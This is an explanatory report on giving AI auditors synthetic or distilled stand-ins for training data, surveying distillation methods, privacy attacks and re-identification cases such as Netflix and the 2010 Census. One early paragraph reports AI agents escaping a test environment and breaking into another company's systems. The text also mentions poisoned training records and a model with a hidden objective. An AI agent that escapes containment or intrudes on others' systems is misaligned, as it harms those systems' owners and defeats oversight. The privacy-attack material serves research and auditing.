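# Can auditors receive synthetic stand-ins for training data without exposing the originals?

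## What auditors want from training data, and what a stand-in is

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines an AI system. The auditor checks how the system behaves, how the developer built it, and whether it complies with the law or the developer's own promises. Much of this work depends on the training data, which is the text, images or records the system learned from. The developer holds that data and is usually unwilling to share it. The people whose medical records, messages or faces are in the data also have an interest in whether it is shared, as do the authors and artists whose works are in it.

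One possible solution is to give the auditor a stand-in, an artificial dataset that replaces the original training data. It can be a small set of optimized examples (distilled data) or a set of invented records drawn from a model of the originals (generated data). This works only if nobody can recover the originals from the stand-in and an auditor who studies the stand-in reaches the conclusions that the originals would have supported.

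*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute in which auditors ask for more access and companies refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. In a recent example from the paper, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report. The investigation concerned a system's behavior, not its training data, but the terms are typical. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) observes that the audited organization mostly decides what the auditor gets to see.

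### Single items and proportions

Some audit questions are about whether a particular item is in the training data at all. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that certain samples are a problem merely because a dataset includes them. These include illegal or harmful images, personal records, copyrighted works, and poisoned records, which an attacker plants to make the trained system misbehave. Some of these are easy to find in the original data. Searching for the right pattern of digits finds social security numbers, and simple matching finds exact copies. Copyright takes more judgment, because someone has to decide how much similarity amounts to infringement. Whether training on copyrighted works counts as fair use is a further legal question, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors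 may need the training data to assess it.

Leaked test questions are also single items. Developers test their systems on standard sets of questions, many of which are public on the web, where developers also collect training text. A system trained on the questions scores better than it should. OpenAI checked for leaked questions in GPT-4's training data, and Meta did the same for Llama 2. Both reported how scores differed between questions that may have leaked and questions that had not. An outsider would need the actual wording of the training text to repeat the check directly.

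Other questions concern proportions. The standard example, used in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that a group of people may make up too much or too little of the training data, which can bias the system. Reuel and colleagues add that a dataset's overall make-up can bias it even when no individual sample is at fault. Two similar questions are how much of the text is false and how good the material is in languages with little text online.

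This division matters because a random sample can estimate proportions well but will usually miss a rare item. If a tenth of a dataset comes from one source, a random sample of 1,000 records will put the share at 10 percent, give or take about 2 points. But if a billion images include 1,000 illegal ones, a random sample of 100,000 will contain 0.1 illegal images on average, so the auditor will most likely see none. A stand-in, unlike a sample, need not contain any real items, so an auditor cannot simply look up a novel or a photograph in it. At best the auditor could infer from the stand-in that the item was among the originals, but a stand-in that protects privacy has to prevent that inference.

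Even complete training data would not answer every question, because a system's accuracy, fairness and robustness also depend on the model's design, its settings and the learning algorithm. The data still helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### What the developer wants to hide

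Developers have people's privacy, copyrighted works and trade secrets to protect. Giving an outsider unrestricted access to training data can break privacy law and can involve copying copyrighted works again. The trade secrets include which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and how it cleaned them, all of which may have taken a lot of work to figure out. Reuel and colleagues add that some developers may not want to reveal that they knowingly trained on illegally collected data.

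Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, describe two problems that make partial disclosure hard. The copy problem is that once a recipient has the information, nothing technical stops them from passing it on. The bundling problem is that proving one fact can require revealing others. A customer who shows a bartender her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her height and address, but her date of birth alone would prove nothing. An auditor who wants to know whether a training set contains one book has the same problem, because the direct way to check exposes the rest of the set.

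A secure stand-in would deal with both problems for people and works. It would work less well for trade secrets, because a stand-in faithful enough for an auditor to answer questions about the mixture of sources also reveals the proportions of that mixture. Distilled data has another drawback for the developer, because it keeps much of the originals' training value in a form that is easy to copy. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) is about the case in which an authorized user passes a distilled set to someone else, who trains an infringing model on it. A developer could reasonably worry that an auditor would do the same.

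### Distilled data

Researchers developed dataset distillation to save storage and computing time. Write T for the original dataset and S for a much smaller artificial one. Let θ(S) be the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that result from training on S, and let L(T; θ) be the average error that a model with parameters θ makes on T. The aim is then

choose S to minimize L(T; θ(S)).

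A model trained only on S should do well on T. The formula doesn't require the items in S to look like those in T, and it doesn't cover secrecy.

The direct way to solve this is a loop inside a loop. The inner loop trains a model on S. The outer loop measures the model's error on T, works back through all the training steps to find how each pixel of S should change, changes it, and starts again. Lei and Tao (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation*, note that working back through a long training run takes a great deal of computation and memory. Most later methods therefore match some by-product of training instead. Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, describe the main ones:

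- Gradient matching. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that some data would make to a model's parameters in one step. The method computes one gradient on the originals and another on S, then alters S until the two agree, and does so again at each step as the model trains.
- Feature matching, which the literature calls distribution matching. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest version the method alters S until its average features equal those of the originals. This avoids the nested loops and is cheaper, though on large datasets the resulting models are often less accurate.
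- Trajectory matching. The method first trains a model on the originals and saves the parameters along the way. It then starts a second model from one of the saved points, trains it on S for a few steps, and measures how far it ends up from a later saved point. S changes until that distance is small.

Researchers have also adapted the gradient and trajectory methods to text. *Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes both and reports that trajectory methods need more computation.

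In *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) distilled CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, to several sizes. They trained a small image-recognition network on each distilled set and compared the results with training on the same number of real photographs chosen at random.

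| Images per class | Total images | Share of original size | Accuracy, distilled images | Accuracy, random real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 500 | 1% | 76.1% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 83.5% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| All | 50,000 | 100% | – | 84.8% |

At 1,000 images per class, the distilled set performed as well as the full one, which no earlier method had managed. Guo and colleagues achieved this partly by matching the later stages of training for the larger distilled sets, since a network learns easy patterns early and hard ones late. Their procedure bears on secrecy because the optimization starts by altering real training photographs rather than random noise. These photographs are chosen because a trained model already classifies them correctly.

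The way these sets are made can make them less useful to an auditor. Whoever makes the distilled set decides how many images each class gets, so counting them reveals nothing about the mix in the originals. The set also suits one kind of model better than others. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues' distilled images gave 55.0 percent accuracy on the type of network used for distilling and 45.4 percent on another type, VGG. The two types did about equally well on random real photographs (33.5 and 32.2 percent). Scale is also a problem. Liu and Du report that existing methods often lose accuracy on large image collections, and developers commonly use tens of terabytes of text for language models.

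### Generated data

To make generated data, someone fits a generative model to the originals and then draws new records from it. The model describes how often each kind of record occurs and which features go together.

The simplest stand-in needs only a table of counts. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) gives a toy example with 24 white men, 33 white women, 13 Black men and 47 Black women. The procedure adds random noise to these counts, then produces artificial records to match the new counts of 22, 35, 10 and 46. None of the 113 artificial records belongs to a real person, and the table still gives a fair picture of the group. However, the smallest category changed the most proportionally. The share of Black men fell from 11.1 to 8.8 percent, which would matter to an auditor looking for under-representation.

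The amount of noise needed depends on the protection one wants. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any output. The number ε (epsilon) sets this limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

For images, text and complicated records, neural networks replace the table. They include large language models and the diffusion models behind many image generators. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of ways to minimize data in machine learning, that a generative model with very many parameters can memorize and reproduce records, especially if it was trained on few. They say that neither generated nor distilled data carries any formal guarantee unless its maker builds in differential privacy. Somebody also usually has to collect the full originals before making a stand-in, so the stand-in protects people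 only from those who receive it instead of the originals.

Distilled and generated data therefore fall short for auditors in different ways. A generative model is trained to reproduce the make-up of the originals, and an auditor asking about proportions needs to know whether it succeeded. Distillation is designed only to reproduce the originals' effect on training, which a distilled set can do perfectly even if its make-up is arbitrary.

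### How researchers measure a leak

Attacks on a stand-in differ in what the attacker wants to learn. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a particular patient's file, and tries to determine whether it was in the original data. If the dataset covers only people with a certain disease, confirming that the record was included reveals that the patient has the disease. Re-identification means linking a record in a released dataset to a particular person. Reconstruction means recovering the content of original records from what the developer released.

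Researchers usually score membership inference by having the attacker guess which records in a balanced set were in the original data. For example, a set might contain 100 records that were in the original data (members) and 100 that were not. If the attacker flags 60 of the members and mistakenly flags 40 of the non-members, the true positive rate is 60 percent and the false positive rate is 40 percent. The attacker has judged 120 of the 200 records correctly, or 60 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. The attack advantage is twice the excess over 50, or 20 points. On a balanced set, it always equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

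A second attacker flags just ten records, all of them members. Its advantage is 10 points, half the first attacker's, but it identifies those ten people with certainty, whereas each person the first attacker flags has a 40 percent chance of being a non-member. An attack can therefore seriously expose a few individuals even when its average performance is near chance, which is why careful studies also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

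### Who has proposed stand-ins for audits

Reuel and colleagues list private third-party access to datasets as an open problem. They point to secure hardware and to systems that run approved queries on data the auditor never sees, but not to stand-ins. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) also favors a kind of query, in which auditors would trace a model's responses to specific training sequences. It considers it plausible that regulators will one day require disclosure of entire training sets to auditors.

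Zaccour and colleagues report that auditors already use synthetic data in practice, and that the consultancy Deloitte and the non-governmental organization Algorithm Audit present it as a workable tool. Yuan and Wang make the most explicit proposal for using it. They argue that an auditor who keeps real records becomes a target for thieves, and should therefore generate a differentially private synthetic copy as soon as the data arrives and keep only that copy. This reduces the damage from a later break-in, but it does not help a developer who distrusts the auditor, because the auditor receives the real data first.

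NVIDIA's *Best Practices*, a blog post promoting MOSTLY AI's software, suggests that an organization generate synthetic replicas of its data inside its own systems and share the replicas with internal and external validators. The demonstration uses tens of millions of artificial mortgages modeled on loans from the US mortgage company Fannie Mae. The post says that nobody can link an artificial loan to a real one, but it states no privacy guarantee and reports no attempted attack.

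The validators in that proposal feed the artificial loans to a model to see how it decides, and do not study the training data itself. Much of the literature on synthetic data in audits is about this use, which is easy to confuse with examining training data. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), for instance, suggests using artificial inputs close to the real ones to test whether small changes disrupt a model's behavior. When Goyal and colleagues count how much "data" an auditor needs, they are counting queries to the model. Test inputs can come from anywhere, as long as they reveal the model's behavior. But they are not evidence of what the developer trained on, so an auditor could not use artificial mortgages, however many, to find out whether a stolen customer file was in the training set.

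Nobody appears to have published an explicit proposal to give distilled data to the auditors of an AI system. The closest work is in medicine, where Thakur, Molaei and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models*, want hospitals to share condensed data (another name for distilled data) with researchers who cannot access patient records. They say that outsiders could audit such a dataset offline, and that it could support "regulatory evaluation". They do not say what an auditor would ask, or test whether the answers would be right.

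Thakur and colleagues adapt distillation to the decision trees and survival models that clinicians commonly use, which do not supply the gradients that ordinary distillation needs. They first train a reference model on the real records. They then create synthetic patients with random values, assign each a label such as "COVID-19" or "no COVID-19", and run the reference model on them. They nudge each value slightly up and down to estimate which changes would bring the predictions into line with the labels and with the average predictions for real patients. They cap the size of each change and add random noise to it before applying it.

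They tried this on six datasets of between 4,024 and 474,886 people, using 50 to 1,000 synthetic patients per class in the prediction tasks. Models trained on the condensed data performed well. For COVID-19 at Portsmouth's hospitals, a model trained on 100 synthetic patients per class ranked a random infected patient above a random uninfected one 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for a model trained on the real records. But the condensed data doesn't preserve the proportions of the real data. In the data for predicting myeloma, a blood cancer, only 98 people in the real training set developed the disease, while the condensed set that worked best contained 500 synthetic cases and 500 synthetic non-cases. An auditor who used that set to estimate how common myeloma was would get 50 percent.

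Thakur and colleagues also compared what models learn from the real and the condensed records, which is closer to an audit. In the diabetes data, the main risk factors ranked in nearly the same order in both models, but their strength differed. One standard step up in body mass index raised the risk of diabetes by 29 percent in the model from real records and by 53 percent in the model from condensed records.

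They report privacy guarantees with ε between about 0.5 and 3.8 and a small allowance for exceptions (δ = 10⁻⁵). Their own membership inference attack, which checked whether real training patients lay closer to the synthetic patients than other real patients did, performed near chance. The formal guarantee is much weaker. By a bound they quote, an ε of 2.6, the value for the Portsmouth set above, rules out only attack advantages of more than about 86 percentage points.

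The stated ε also probably does not cover the whole procedure. The procedure adds noise only when it updates the synthetic patients, but the reference model that guides each update was trained on the real records without noise. In addition, the calculation of ε assumes that each step uses a random sample of the real patients, whereas the reference model carries some information from all its training patients into every step.

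## Distilled images that people cannot read

Many distilled images look like colored static or a blurred smear. Researchers who propose sharing them often take this as a sign that they are safe. Nobody can recognize a person in such an image, and each image mixes traces of many originals, so it seems to expose no one.

The argument that distilled images protect privacy because people cannot read them is common in work on federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a model together without pooling their raw data. In *FedCache 2.0* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), each device distills its own data and sends the result to a server, which passes it on to other devices. The paper's privacy appendix shows original and distilled pictures from three image collections side by side. Cars, birds and the outlines of people are easy to make out in the originals. The distilled versions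 are "significantly obscured and unidentifiable", with only rough color and shape left, and the paper concludes that they lack the detail needed to recover the originals. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dataset Distillation* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls its distilled samples "visually obfuscated" and says that they "all seem randomly generated".

The best version of the argument also compares the amount of data before and after distillation. Xu and colleagues distill the 5,000 photographs in each CIFAR-10 class into 20 images of the same size. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), so about 15 million numbers become about 61,000. Twenty images cannot hold all the detail in 5,000 photographs, however it is encoded, so most of it must be lost. This is a good reason to think that the typical original is safe, but a much weaker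 reason to think that any particular one is, because the 20 images have enough room to store a few originals in full.

The argument also works only for images. Pan and colleagues distill street sounds and phone sensor readings too, but their side-by-side comparison covers only images. People already can't interpret raw sensor readings by looking at them, and nobody would call them anonymous for that reason.

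### Searching for the nearest original

In *Privacy for Free*, Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) measured how closely distilled images resembled the originals, rather than judging only by eye. They distilled photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to train a gender classifier, using feature matching and starting from random noise. They then searched the originals for the faces most similar to each distilled image, using two measures. Pixel distance compares two images point by point. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from each image, and it agrees better with people's judgments of similarity.

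The originals closest to the distilled face had a similar facial outline but differed in finer details such as eye shape. Dong and colleagues conclude that an attacker could not use similarity to recover the originals from the distilled images.

The failed match is evidence that the distilled faces are not near copies of anyone's photograph, since either measure would pick up a near copy. But if a distilled face combines many originals, it should be far from each of them, whether or not someone could recover them by analyzing the whole distilled set together. LPIPS is also designed to track the differences people notice, so searching with it is largely an automated version of comparing images by eye. A face-recognition system may rely on other features. The published result is a handful of example faces with their distances. It includes no overall match rate and no comparison with photographs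 left out of the distillation, so it doesn't show whether the originals are any closer to the distilled faces than photographs of other people are.

### Unreadable to people, readable to software

The argument depends on the assumption that images people cannot read carry no recoverable information. In *Unrecognizable Yet Identifiable*, Zakharov, Kuznetsov and Frontoni (2024) deliberately created images that break this assumption. They wanted login systems to store face images that would be useless to a thief who looked at them, so they trained a network to change each photograph as much as possible while barely changing the features that a face-recognition model extracts from it.

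For the ten politicians whose results are listed, the pixel distance between a photograph and its distorted version was about six to seven times the distance between two ordinary photographs. A search by pixel distance would therefore have found no matches. Yet a mock login system made the right decision 95 percent of the time when it compared new photographs with the distorted images, and 94 percent of the time when it stored the real photographs instead.

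*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a light form of encryption for training images that is closer to distillation, because it blends images. The method mixes each private photograph with a few others, typically three to five, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. A model can still learn from the results, though they "look like random pixel vectors to the human eye", according to *TextHide* (2020), a follow-up for text. Huang and colleagues argued that recovering the photographs would require solving a hard computational problem, and published a challenge of 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones.

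Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered all 100 private photographs, nearly identical to the originals, in under an hour. The sign flips added no protection. Each photograph had been mixed into about 100 encoded images, and a neural network predicted with 91 percent accuracy whether two of those images shared a source. Once the attackers had grouped the images by source, they could separate each photograph from everything mixed in with it, without needing any single encoded image to be legible.

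The third case concerns systems that let an organization such as a bank check a customer's face without seeing it. The customer's device converts the photograph into a template that people cannot read but the bank's software can match. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a face-recognition model to extract the identity from such templates, then had an image generator draw a new face with that identity. They tested the new faces on two commercial face-verification services. Amazon's accepted the new face as the same person in 75 to nearly 100 percent of cases, depending on the protection method. The table shows the acceptance rates for the other service, Face++, alongside those for an older kind of attack in which a network tries to redraw the original photograph directly.

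| Protection method | Redrawing the photograph, original training | Redrawing the photograph, better training | Extracting the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| PartialFace | 0.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
| DecoyFace | – | 1.4% | 81.0% |

MinusFace and PartialFace reported that their templates resisted attempts to redraw the original faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues found that the attacking network had been badly trained, and that with better training it went from almost never succeeding to succeeding almost every time. A failed attack may therefore reflect a weak attacker rather than well-protected data. DecoyFace mixes in another person's face, and redrawing produces that decoy. The redrawn picture makes the method look successful, but the template still reveals the real person's identity most of the time.

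Guo, Qian and colleagues also linked protected photographs to other photographs of the same person, in a gallery of more than 107,000 images. The top match was correct for 48 to 90 percent of the people tested, depending on the method. Those protected photographs are meant to fool only software and stay recognizable to friends and family, so this result has little bearing on images that people cannot read.

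### Does blending many originals help?

The face results show that images people cannot read can still carry information, but they do not show that distilled images leak information about the originals. Most of the face schemes transform one photograph at a time, and they preserve identity by design, whereas a set distilled for telling cats from trucks is not meant to preserve identity.

InstaHide does blend images, but its ratio of blends to originals is very different. The InstaHide challenge contained 50 encoded images for every private photograph, whereas Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set has one distilled image for every 250 originals. Carlini and colleagues' attack would not work on the distilled set because it relied on having far more blends than photographs to solve for, and an attacker here would have to recover 5,000 photographs from 20 images.

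The small size of the release helps here, however, rather than the blending. Huang and colleagues themselves showed that blending alone is insecure. If the same photograph goes into several blends, an attacker can find those blends and average out the other images. If the other images come from a public collection, the attacker can identify and subtract them. Carlini and colleagues found that mixing more images into each encoding strengthened their attack, presumably because each photograph then left traces in more encodings.

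But developers have a reason to release larger sets, which usually train better models. The CIFAR-10 set that matched the full collection had 1,000 images per class, or one for every five originals.

Xu and colleagues' own privacy test suggests that distilled images may reveal more when each one is made from fewer originals. They distilled small datasets that each contained a main category, such as beetles, and a second category, either babies or beds. An attacker tried to tell from the distilled images which second category the dataset contained. If the images contained only features of the main category, as intended, the attacker would be right half the time. Six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 250 originals per distilled image, were right 47 to 55 percent of the time, and six on CIFAR-100, with 25 originals per distilled image, were right 50 to 63 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute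 the difference to the ratio of originals to distilled images. Twelve attacks are not many, and the highest figure is far below the roughly 90 percent that ordinary classifiers reached on the main tasks. Even so, software could sometimes get information out of images that look random.

Carlini and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to distillation. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns a dataset of n records into something else from which a model can learn to be right at least 51 percent of the time, under mild conditions on the task. For any such procedure, there are two datasets that differ in a single record and that an attacker can tell apart with a probability of

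1/2 + (an amount of at least the order of 1/n).

So no useful stand-in can be perfectly secret in the sense cryptographers require of encryption. But for a dataset of 50,000 records, an advantage of this order could be tiny, and the theorem does not show that any particular distilled set exposes anyone.

### Starting images

Distillation has to start from something, and the usual choices are random noise and real photographs from the originals. Dong and colleagues worked out what difference this makes for feature matching in the simplest case, where the network that extracts the features is linear. Write m for the average of all the originals in a class, and m₀ for the average of the starting images. If distillation starts from real photographs x₁, x₂ and so on, then the i-th distilled image is

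sᵢ = xᵢ + (m − m₀).

Every starting photograph shifts by the same amount, just enough to make their average match that of the whole class. If there are many starting photographs, their average is already close to the class average, so the shift is small and each distilled image is a slightly altered real photograph. Dong and colleagues' example pictures look like this. The smaller shift also explains why feature matching produces more realistic images when the distilled set is larger.

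If distillation starts from noise images z₁, z₂ and so on, which average out to zero, the result is instead

sᵢ = zᵢ + m.

Each distilled image is now the class average plus noise, and each of the 5,000 originals contributes one part in 5,000 of that average. The illegibility argument is about images like these, but models learn very little from them. On CIFAR-10, models trained on them reached about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

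The images that started from noise came out clearer with a nonlinear network, the kind people use in practice. Dong and colleagues suggest that each image may then be an average over a smaller group of similar photographs, such as brown horses facing right on grass. If so, an unusual photograph could be averaged with few others and be less well concealed, although they did not test this.

The choice of starting images therefore matters more than how the finished images look. Xu and colleagues start from random values. Pan and colleagues, who argue that their images protect privacy because people cannot read them, start with one real photograph per class on each device and use distilled data from other devices in later rounds. The 1,000-image sets mentioned above also started from real photographs. Long optimization can make a starting photograph unrecognizable, but InstaHide's images were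 unrecognizable too, and researchers still recovered photographs from them. Dong and colleagues' membership tests, which a later section covers, identified the starting photographs far more often than chance.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation* that starting from noise is not always enough. They distilled 50 photographs of each of 150 people into ten images per person for training face-recognition models. They did this for four kinds of photographs, including surveillance images and faces at extreme angles. An attacker who had the original photographs then tried to match each distilled image to the right person. Random guessing would succeed 0.67 percent of the time.

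With an ordinary distillation method that starts from noise, the attacker succeeded in 24 to 29 percent of tries on the photographs that varied most in age, and in 89 to 97 percent on the other three kinds. Blending did not help because each distilled image was made from photographs of one person, and the average of 50 photographs of one woman is still a picture of her. A set in which each class contains thousands of different people, like Dong and colleagues' two gender classes, should be much safer in this respect. The test also does not isolate the effect of illegibility, since Chen and colleagues note that ordinary distilled faces keep some of the source's appearance.

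Chen and colleagues' own method reduced the attacks' average success rate to 0.70 percent, about the same as chance. Before distilling, it applies a secret rotation to the features that a face-recognition model uses to tell people apart. The resulting artificial people differ from one another just as the real ones do, but none of them corresponds to a real person. The rotation also makes the images look more abstract, but the evidence for their safety is that software failed to match them. That evidence covers only the attacks the researchers tried and assumes that the publisher keeps the rotation secret or destroys it.

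The illegibility argument does not apply to other recent methods. Chen and colleagues distinguish distillation that optimizes pixels from distillation that uses a generative model. The second kind includes methods built on diffusion models, which produce realistic pictures. An auditor would recognize objects and faces in these pictures, so a developer would need another reason to call them safe to share.

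### What an auditor can do with an unreadable image

Looking through a sample of the data is one of the simplest things an auditor can do. It can reveal photographs of children, watermarks from a picture agency, wrong labels, or a class of "doctors" made up almost entirely of white men. An auditor can't find any of these by looking at distilled images that resemble static.

The auditor could use software instead, such as a face-recognition model to check whether a particular person's photographs were in the training data. But an attacker can run the same software, so images that hide this information from an attacker also hide it from the auditor.

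Chen and colleagues ran a standard program that estimates race, gender and age on their protected faces and compared its answers with those for the people the faces came from. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) was 23.5 percent for race, 50.3 percent for gender and 15.4 percent for age, close to the 25, 50 and 16.7 percent expected from guessing. This is good for the privacy of the people in the photographs, but an auditor who used the program to check whether the training data contained enough women or older people would learn almost nothing.

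An auditor could at least inspect realistic distilled images by eye, but like any stand-in, these images might not contain the watermark or offensive picture the auditor is looking for.

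## Re-identification in datasets released as anonymous

The usual way to hide people in tables and text is to delete their names. Organizations have long published records this way, expecting that nobody could tell whose they were, and researchers have tested that expectation on real releases. Those releases contained real people's records or exact counts of real people, not synthetic stand-ins, but the ways they failed to hide people help predict what an attacker could do with a stand-in.

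### Hospital records and the arithmetic of uniqueness

In the 1990s Massachusetts gave researchers hospital records of state employees with the names removed. The records still included each patient's date of birth, sex and ZIP code. Voter registers list the same facts next to names, and in 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used one to identify the medical record of the state's governor, William Weld.

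Re-identification requires a person whose combination of facts is unique in the released data and an outside source that connects those facts to a name. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney explains that any unique combination found in both datasets will work, whether or not the facts are demographic.

A rough calculation shows how a few common facts can single out one person. Suppose an attacker is looking for a woman born on March 3, 1961, in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents. About 5,000 of them are women. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 62 of those women were born in 1961. Each of the other 61 has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing her birthday, so the chance that none of them does is about 85 percent. Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and ZIP code single out 87 percent of Americans. If the release had given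 only the year of birth, about 62 women would have matched.

Sweeney identified one man, William Weld, who was an unusually easy target. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) argues that the voter register left out many residents, so it could not prove that nobody else matched the record, and that Weld's hospital stay had been in the news. The case still strongly influenced the federal privacy rule for health records. The simplest way to comply with that rule includes removing full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

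One defense is to release only a sample of the records, so that a record that seems to match a person might belong to someone else with the same attributes. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model that estimates from an incomplete dataset how likely a match is to be correct. Across 210 populations, the model's scores for telling unique people from others ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. This estimate concerns uniqueness, so an attacker would still have to find out the 15 attributes for each target.

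### Movie ratings

Facts that aren't in any official register can also identify people. In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. The release contained ratings and dates but no names. Netflix told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because the release was a small sample and the company had altered some of the data.

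*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that people can be re-identified in movie-rating data released as anonymous. The attacker knows a few movies the target has rated, and roughly what ratings they gave and when. A program compares this information with every record in the dataset, giving more weight to movies few people have rated. It names the best match only if that record scores well above the second best.

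In simulations, eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68 percent of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. So few ratings are needed because viewing histories overlap very little. Most subscribers had nobody similar to them in the whole dataset, even when compared only by which movies they had rated.

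The simulated attackers got their facts from the Netflix records themselves. To test real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the movie website IMDb and found strong matches for two of them in the Netflix data. The matches were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second-best record, though nobody confirmed the identifications. The private Netflix ratings matched to one man gave clues to his politics and religion that his public ratings did not. Netflix canceled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

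Netflix's alterations to the data gave little protection. Two acquaintances of the researchers supplied their real rating histories, which showed that Netflix had changed at most 1 of one person's 306 ratings and 5 of the other's 229. Heavier changes would have hidden people better but spoiled the data for the contest. Anyone making synthetic data for an auditor faces the same trade-off.

### Rebuilding census records from tables

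For small areas, the US Census Bureau published only counts from the 2010 census, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 on a block. It kept the individual records confidential and swapped some households between locations before counting, to add uncertainty. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of them current or former Bureau staff, reconstructed individual records from these counts in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

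Abowd and colleagues give the example of a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 16 residents. The tables show 12 Black residents, four white residents and no Hispanic ones. They also show one man aged 67 to 69 and one white man in that age range, so these must be the same person. Similar deductions leave only one set of 16 records that fits all the tables. Anyone who knows the man's name, address and age can now look up how his census record describes his race and ethnicity. His neighbors probably knew that already, but Abowd and colleagues point out that other published tables could expose more private facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

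They used software to search for records for the whole country that fit 34 sets of tables. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit when ages were grouped into the bands that the tables use. An attacker can confirm that no other set fits using only public data. The rebuilt records include the Bureau's swaps, but the swapped file still agreed with the original answers for 96 percent of people.

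Abowd and colleagues attached names to the rebuilt records by matching them to commercial databases of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, which produced 166 million matches. They then compared the race and ethnicity in each matched record with the person's confidential answers. Both were correct for 68 million people, or 41 percent of the matches.

Critics replied that the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment proved little. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that chance would produce most of the matches. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar point by guessing that everyone has the majority race of their block. The paper calls this method a "non-attack" because census data is supposed to allow such inferences.

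Abowd and colleagues made such guesses themselves, using the same commercial databases. They looked separately at unusual residents, whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common answer on their block and who were the only person there of their sex and age band. The table covers the unusual residents of blocks with only one possible reconstruction.

| People the attacker makes a guess about | Correct using rebuilt records | Correct guessing the block's most common answer | Correct guessing in proportion to the block's make-up |
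|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Unusual residents | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The critics were right about the overall figure, since guessing the most common answer did better than the attack. Much of the problem was the commercial databases, because even the real confidential records would have scored only 49.4 percent with them. For unusual residents, however, the attack almost always succeeded where guessing almost always failed. It was correct for 560,000 of them, and would have been correct for 2.3 million if the attacker had accurate names and ages.

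Another critic, Muralidhar (2022), objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. This is compatible with Abowd and colleagues' findings. A few possible reconstructions of each of many blocks multiply into an enormous number of national reconstructions, but any two of these differ in at most 20 percent of their records. If ages are grouped into bands, they are identical on most blocks.

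The dispute also depends on what counts as a leak. Abowd and colleagues cite Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 percent of residents are white. Anyone can guess that a woman who lives there is white, and the guess would be just as good if she had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues therefore count something as a leak only if an attacker learns it because her own record was included. This is a sensible rule for audits too, because an auditor who learns the make-up of a dataset will make better guesses about the people in it.

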